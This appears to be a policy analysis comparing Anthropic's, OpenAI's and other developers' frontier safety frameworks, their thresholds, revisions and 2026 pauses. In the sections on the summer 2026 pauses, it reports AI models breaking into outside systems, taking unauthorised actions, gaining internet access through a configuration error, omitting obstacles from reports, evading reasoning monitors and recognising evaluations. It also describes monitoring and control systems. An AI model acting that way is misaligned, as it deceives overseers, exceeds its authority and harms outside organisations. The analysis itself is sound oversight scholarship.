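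| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that neither users nor people who steal the weights become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new and worse weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detection | The same argument, covering well-funded groups |
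| Sabotage by AI systems | Publish what the company knows about its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely |
| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of models' behaviour, and outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed thieves, malicious staff up to the chief executive, and the AI itself |

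The gap between the columns is narrow in the first row, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. It is widest in the last row, where the company expects to lead the industry but says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

The duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors. All but the last depend on a highly capable model, meaning one that meets the threshold for automated research.

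| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay until it does |
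| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard which Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

No row in the table covers a race with a careless competitor that is close behind, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. In that situation, the policy leaves the company free to continue.

Version 3.0 also reverses the effect of uncertainty. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to add safeguards if it could not tell how dangerous its model was, whereas under version 3.0, if Anthropic can't tell how close or how careful its rivals are, it lacks the evidence that would oblige it to wait. The second row is especially demanding because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If Anthropic can't assess even one rival's safeguards, the duty is suspended, even if all the rivals are in fact careful.

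The first row limits how long a delay can last. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and counts a lead of three months or more as significant. If its rivals continue at full speed while it delays, its duty to delay ends after about three months because its lead is no longer significant, whether or not the model is safe by then.

If every developer adopted the second row, they would be in an assurance game, in which each has to keep up if the others all have strong protections, but none has to start if the others have none. Only the first row requires a developer to move first, and only if that developer is clearly ahead.

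### Risk Reports in place of a rule

Under version 2.0, Anthropic wrote Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports to show whether a model needed stronger protections and whether it had them. Version 3.0 replaced these with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each one, the company describes the dangers it has considered, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

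A Risk Report can therefore conclude that the danger is high and that Anthropic should continue anyway. If an important part of the argument is that other companies' models already impose similar risks, the report has to compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board, must then approve the report.

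The policy requires external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that outside researchers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there, and they publish their criticisms. These reviews are a check on secrecy, but whether a model counts as highly capable depends on the same threshold for automated research that Anthropic has found hard to apply.

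The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Some are much more precise than the old thresholds. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers that matched all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own performance, but the goal and deadline were clear.

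### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic had revised version 3.0 four times by July. The revisions defined the pace of progress and, in April, added that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. Later that month, Anthropic gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, a modest gain in independence.

In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, a model would cross this threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately funded teams with expert support to build weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the model would have to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists such a project would otherwise need to recruit, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to meet and the second makes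 it easier, so it isn't obvious whether the threshold is higher or lower overall.

The July revision also reduced the number of employees who must receive complete Risk Reports, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200. The rest get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic wants to protect sensitive details as it grows, but fewer employees can now check whether the redactions conceal a problem.

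Version 3.4 was still the latest in August. Anthropic revised the Roadmap again on 19 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company now plans to propose a policy framework on the speed of AI research, because rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

### Anthropic's reasons

One of Anthropic's two main reasons for abandoning the unilateral promise is that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. It therefore asks for a strong argument and accepts that companies may disagree about what counts as one.

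The other is competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this had not yet happened. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June 2026 Anthropic said that a pause by one company would mostly let others take the lead. It believes a useful pause needs several well-funded developers and agreed rules for starting, ending and supervising it.

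Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this argument only where rivals would race whether or not a developer paused. Anthropic hasn't shown that its competitors would keep racing if it paused.

GovAI accepts the change with reservations. On balance, it thinks honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. It also thinks the net effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies react.

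### Whether the old promise was worth anything

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rules. But thezvi, the pen name of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that people had relied on those rules, some of them when making important decisions. Breaking them makes it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic's next promise, and harder for developers and governments to coordinate. If the company best known for caution can't keep such a commitment, others have little reason to make one.

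The second part of thezvi's critique is that the new text is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and decides for itself what counts as a strong argument. He also finds it odd for a company to describe what would keep the world safe and then not promise to do that much. He cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who thinks voluntary self-governance will have failed if Anthropic doesn't meet its own recommendations, at least while it leads.

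These objections are strong mainly because of the timing. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before having to meet it. It dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out the threshold for AI research. If a developer can revise a promise whenever the trigger comes close, the promise restrains the developer only while the trigger is far away and keeping the promise requires no sacrifice.

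Anthropic can fairly reply that a company learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it, so that is also when it will discover that it wrote the threshold badly. Not every revision has favoured the company, since it added a weapons threshold in 2025 and gave the Trust more power in 2026. A practice that companies can break can still be useful, because lawmakers can require what companies have already shown to be feasible.

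Still, the pattern is consistent with a company that kept its promises only when they required little sacrifice. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on weak evidence when that meant inconveniencing biologists, but withdrew its promise when the next trigger might have meant a long pause. Its belief that a lone pause would do no good would also explain this behaviour, so its record can't show which explanation is right. Either way, rivals and regulators shouldn't count on a unilateral promise that requires a large sacrifice.

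Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, made a similar complaint in October 2026, and Amodei's answer relied mainly on what Anthropic had given up elsewhere. thezvi summarises his defence of the new policy as a need for flexibility. One of Amodei's examples was that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better protection against cyberattacks. He thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. Because holding back a model means giving up an advantage, the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the wording of its policy, but it doesn't show when the company will do the same again.

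### Retroactive if-then commitments

One response to shifting thresholds is to use those people would have set before anyone had a reason to move them. An online proposal for retroactive if-then commitments asks companies to behave as though they had written their commitments several years ago. It suggests that a reasonable person in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Because models have since done these things or come close, the proposal argues, developers should pause until, at a minimum, safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and companies have put them in place. This would apply even if the evidence is ambiguous, because the reason to pause is that a system looks potentially dangerous.

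The proposal identifies a real problem, because behaviour that would have alarmed people in 2020 can seem normal by 2026 if it arrived gradually. But nobody made the promise it imagines, so somebody has to invent it now, already knowing what models can do. That person can choose a trigger that models have or haven't met, depending on whether they want a pause.

Early thresholds can also be wrong. In 2023 Anthropic planned to require stricter protections for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. A year later it decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, warranted only more testing. That judgement may have been self-serving, but a rule that bound companies to their first guesses would also bind them to the bad ones. The condition for ending the pause is no clearer than the triggers, since safety researchers rarely all agree.

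A more modest version could use promises that companies really made. Anthropic's old policies are public, so an auditor could report each year how the company's current models would fare under versions 1.0 and 2.2. The company could still argue that the old rule was mistaken, but it would have to do so case by case and in public.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In late July 2026, reports appeared that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. She mentions two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said the pause covered its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments,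 the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. It had also halted external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities.

Version 3.4 didn't require these pauses, because no incident, however serious, triggers its duties to delay. Two of the three situations in its appendix involve a highly capable model and evidence about competitors, and the third doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay. The company had said only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy didn't cover, and it seems to have done so here. Earlier versions might not have required a pause either, because they also tied their main duties to a model's capabilities rather than its past actions.

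The same is true of the delay in November 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's own policy did not require the company's most visible acts of restraint in 2026. Outsiders couldn't have predicted them from the policy's text, which also sets no condition for when such a pause should end.

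Anthropic's chief executive has since made another conditional promise. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He added that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but didn't say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

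## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made an even more open-ended promise in 2018, when it committed to stop competing if a trustworthy rival was close to building artificial general intelligence first. Its later Preparedness Framework depends mainly on tests of its own models, which it can assess much more easily than a rival's progress.

### The 2018 promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might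 be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If rivals believed the promise, it could reduce the pressure to race, because a careful leader wouldn't need to cut corners to stay ahead of OpenAI. In a later essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI listed the clause among the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. A rival's success triggers the clause, and the rival doesn't have to promise anything in return.

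To apply the clause, somebody has to judge whether a project has the right values, whether it is careful enough, how near AGI is and who will build it first. Suppose OpenAI's managers give a rival a 55 percent chance of building AGI within two years and their own company 60 percent. The rival meets the suggested trigger, but the managers could argue that it isn't about to succeed before OpenAI does. If they lower the rival's chance to 45 percent, it no longer meets the trigger. No test can show which estimate is right, and neither can the outcome, since both estimates allow for success and failure.

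OpenAI's managers would also make this estimate knowing little about the rival's unpublished work. If they decided the condition was met, they would have to give up their main business, so they would have a strong incentive to find fault with the rival's values.

The promise's current status is unclear. In April 2026, after OpenAI published a new set of principles, Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for such a project. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also describes a shift in focus from the Charter, with more emphasis on AI's economic benefits. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the clause intact.

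### High and Critical capabilities

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and issued version 2 on 15 April 2025. The framework deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
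| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
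| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model rated High makes an existing danger significantly worse. OpenAI must protect it from theft and, for biology and cybersecurity, add safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical creates an unprecedented danger, so it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

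For Critical models, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it hadn't specified any, as the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement shows how late a measurable trigger can come. In OpenAI's example, each generation of models takes four weeks instead of about 20, and this pace must last "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would have built about three generations by the time it could confirm the trend, or roughly 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this speed-up a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent",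 which might give an earlier warning but is much harder to define.

To classify a model, OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. If a model scores that high, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or an assessment by outside experts. It then weighs all the evidence to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do.

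The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it, although the board can reverse those decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the process, in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team still exists.

### When a rival's model is already dangerous

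The framework's escape clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this is the case, check the overall risk, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

Fortune (2025) exaggerated the change when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium risk. OpenAI rated models with their safeguards in place under the first version of the framework, but under version 2 it rates the underlying capability and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The clause on rivals' releases also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not abandon them.

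The check on overall risk could be weak. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 80 percent of determined attackers and OpenAI's stop 99 percent, and OpenAI then lowers its figure to 85 percent. If attackers use only the rival's model, 20 percent succeed both before and after the change, so OpenAI can say that overall risk is the same. If they try both models and their chances of success on each are independent, the share who succeed rises from about 21 to 32 percent. The framework doesn't specify which assumption OpenAI should make.

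OpenAI also needs to know a good deal about its rivals to use the clause. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said that it had paused training, even though this hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Under the framework, a developer in that position can't relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic is released from its main duties to delay when it lacks such knowledge about its rivals.

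### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators, describes this kind of precaution in general terms.

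The precaution didn't stop the release, partly because OpenAI had prepared for it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, the company set out plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls.

OpenAI then routinely treated later models in the GPT-5 family as High in biology and released them with the same safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a November 2026 system card in which OpenAI no longer cites precaution and determines that both models meet the threshold.

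Cybersecurity followed a similar course. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, was very capable in the field but below High. It then began to plan as though each new model could reach High. When it announced this, it described High models as able to break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or to give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. The framework's definition of the trigger differs slightly, because a model could also qualify by automating routine attacks on reasonably protected targets.

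OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, and that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he described it as the first model that "hits" High.

The safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, and limiting advanced capabilities to trusted users. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence. As with ChatGPT agent, the written threshold led OpenAI to add protections, and the release went ahead.

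### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. These safeguards are meant to keep a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. The group argued that the release violated SB 53, California's AI safety law.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though the company also called the wording "ambiguous". The dispute is about long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

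| | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards are due | When a model is High in cybersecurity | When a model is High in cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy |
| Best support in the framework | The list of required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy | The description of the risk, next to that list, begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" |
| What follows for GPT-5.3-Codex | The High rating alone required the safeguards | The High rating alone didn't require them |

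The Midas Project's reading is more natural than OpenAI's. Ten months earlier, before anyone had a stake in how the rule applied to this model, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. The system card also states that OpenAI was activating the safeguards associated with a High rating, and it mentions an exception only elsewhere. OpenAI's reading does have some basis in the text. A model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape the company's controls, so it would make sense to require these safeguards only for models that can.

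According to an appendix to the framework, one way for OpenAI to satisfy the misalignment requirement is to show through tests that a model lacks autonomy. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI had to provide that evidence or use other safeguards, but if OpenAI is right, it had to do neither until it found that the model was autonomous. They disagree about who bears the burden of proof, which matters a great deal when the tests are uncertain.

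The framework requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention public release. Whether OpenAI broke the rule may therefore depend on how widely its own staff used the model, which outsiders can't easily check.

No public ruling on the complaint is known. In July 2026, the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presented the case as an example of evading the rules, part of a pattern in which companies don't keep commitments that conflict with a release. OpenAI clarified the ambiguous wording in its own favour in the safety report released with the model, just when the rule would have required something of it, though this doesn't prove bad faith.

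The same argument may not arise under California law again. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the document that SB 53 requires. The new framework contains no rule linking High cyber capability to safeguards against misalignment, and no instruction to halt development. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but the Preparedness Framework's most demanding promises are now outside OpenAI's SB 53 document.

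### Astra and the halt clause

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, wasn't involved. But on 6 August, OpenAI concluded from early test results that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day.

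OpenAI immediately tightened security around Astra, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent, including in training. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI gave several pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
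- Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and discovered two unknown flaws along the way.
- In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.
- It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

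These impressive results are much more direct evidence than OpenAI had for its earlier precautionary ratings. Whether they meet the threshold is still a matter of judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the examples from experts cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had evidence that it didn't publish.

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release and made the model available in September. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its advanced cyber abilities. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also relied on classifiers and user monitoring.

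In another test, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did. This is encouraging only if Astra would behave the same way outside a test. The result is harder to trust because thezvi considers Astra highly aware of when people are evaluating it, even though it sometimes doesn't say so.

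Ordinary users bore part of the burden. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might be able to review an action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API would stop.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its stopping rule. Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI never announced a complete halt. It continued work that met the new controls, and on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra Critical, it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model.

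OpenAI has two possible defences. First, the framework doesn't specify where the company must set out its Critical standard, and OpenAI had publicly described many of its new controls by 18 August. Second, the company could say that until September it knew only that Astra might be Critical. The second is hard to reconcile with its practice at the High level, where OpenAI treated a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't rule that out. Applying the same precaution at the Critical level could have meant stopping work on the flagship, rather than adding safeguards to a release.

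The promised revision also came too late to help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described changes to the framework as future work on 18 August, and the September announcement didn't mention a new version. OpenAI chose Astra's safeguards, tested them and declared them sufficient in less than four weeks, without a published Critical standard to compare them with. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but the framework gave outsiders little way to judge this.

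### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's stoppages in 2026 mostly had other causes. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

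The second pause followed another incident. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, after cutting the models off from the internet.

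In late September OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Hale, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 29 September 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised task and how it told users about its work.

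| Date | Decision | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Written threshold, as a precaution |
| 5 February 2026 | Treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Written threshold, as a precaution |
| July to August 2026 | Pause training on models intended for release for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August 2026 | Pause work on Astra that doesn't meet new controls | Written threshold, as a precaution |
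| Until 28 August 2026 | Hold back the largest training run | Managers' judgement, after the incident and the warning about Astra |
| 1 September 2026 | Designate Astra as Critical and limit its release | Written threshold |
| September to 1 October 2026 | Pause training of the most capable models | Unauthorised internet access |
| Late September 2026 | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Managers' judgement of the model's behaviour |

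The framework's capability thresholds mostly led OpenAI to add protections while it continued its work. Only one threshold stopped any work, and it stopped only the work that failed the new security requirements. The broader pauses came after models had done something they shouldn't have. Because the thresholds are based on what models can do, a model that oversteps its authority doesn't trigger them unless it is also capable enough to reach one.

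These stoppages were expensive. OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run, rather than 20 percent of the company's total. If the supply for running and monitoring those models were fixed, monitoring would take about a sixth of it.

OpenAI has also written some smaller triggers that deal with uncertainty better than the framework does. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Staff therefore have to justify continuing, and the deadline prevents a long argument about the evidence. Such a rule is much easier to follow for one training task than for a whole model, because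 a false alarm wastes hours instead of months.

A system called Control Room now lets OpenAI carry out these pauses more quickly. A model needs Control Room's permission before producing each answer, and OpenAI can stop a task within 35 seconds. The monitor, which is an AI model, can also order a stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests in frontier research until it is working again.

Decisions about whole models remain less predictable. In November, OpenAI said that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. But it also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the framework requires the group to review every covered deployment. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed individual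 safety measures, but neither had announced a general halt to releases.

A week earlier OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. The framework requires only security controls at that level. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI had said it held back GPT-6.1 partly because that model communicated poorly about its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been better than GPT-6.1 at this, but OpenAI has never published a threshold for honest reporting, so outsiders can't tell how much improvement OpenAI required before release.

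## The Seoul commitments and the thresholds companies set for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own policy and can revise it alone. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, they and 14 other organisations each promised to set their own threshold for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below it.

### What the signatories promised

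Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to monitor how close its models are to them. It must also explain in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can keep the risk that low, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

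On paper this is stricter than the current policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, because it makes no exception for careless rivals. But signatories may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publicly give their reasons. They also control almost every part of the trigger:

- How much risk is intolerable. A company can define its thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people will use the model.
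- Who checks. The text says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it doesn't say who should do so. Companies consult governments "as appropriate".
- What the public learns. A company can withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from publishing would be out of proportion to the benefit.
- Which models count. The promise covers only models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that it has none.

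The companies' thresholds differ widely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that xAI's framework covers events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people, injured few others and caused $5 billion in damage would be a catastrophe under xAI's definition but would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's, which requires thousands of casualties or far more damage.

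Governments had planned to narrow these differences. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. Two years later, the companies' frameworks still used their own thresholds.

### Who signed and who published

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. They all promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

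This required little of the leading developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind (2024) dated its first version 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Some others waited until the last moment. In a talk dated 9 February, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) said that more companies would probably publish the next morning.

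METR (2025) counted 12 published policies in March, although xAI's was still a draft. The December edition of the same study, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), also counted 12, even though four more companies had joined the commitments since Seoul. Ten of the 12 came from the original 16 signatories, and the other two from Magic and Nvidia. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai), were not on METR's list ten months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework.

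### Four companies' triggers

The table compares two large American developers and xAI with Z.ai. The first column is based on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and the others on the Future of Life Institute's review.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2026 | August 2025 | None published |
| Wording of the trigger | For cyberattacks, enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Releasing the model (High) or continuing to develop it (Critical) could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic threat scenario | A "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None; it signed a Chinese pledge to define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
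| Who decides | "The appropriate governance function" | The company; reviewers found no board power over deployment | No defined authority | No published governance structure |
| Promised response | Secure the weights, add safeguards, and release only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Safeguards for each threat scenario that can withstand realistic attackers | Safety training, instructions to the model and filters, none tied to a threshold | None of its own beyond the Seoul promise |
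| Dependence on rivals | A rival's weaker safeguards can make a release more acceptable | Reviewers' general criticism of all developers | Reviewers' general criticism of all developers | None published |

The reviewers' general criticism is that developers don't have to apply their frameworks strictly when competitors have no similar practices. Google DeepMind's framework supports this criticism most clearly. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Google can also treat its security measures as adequate if they match what other companies apply to similar models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes similar provisions in several companies' frameworks.

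The Seoul promise is about whether a model's risk is intolerable, whereas these provisions are about how much risk the model adds. Suppose the first poorly protected model raises the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points, and each later one adds half a point. Ten more companies could each decide that their own release was acceptable, but together their releases would double the increase to ten points.

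Meta's framework uses scores on a set of simple test challenges for some cyberattacks, and a model that falls below the required score can't be rated above "moderate". But Meta discloses no scores for chemical and biological weapons. xAI has numerical thresholds, including one for its own test of biology and chemistry questions, but no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

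The same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's, even when the thresholds are similar. A model reaches Google's highest threshold for AI research if it can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost as the people. Anthropic's equivalent allows up to five times the cost. A model that could replace all the researchers at three times their cost would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's.

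### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model can improve between assessments, so the company also sets an alert threshold below each level. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment.

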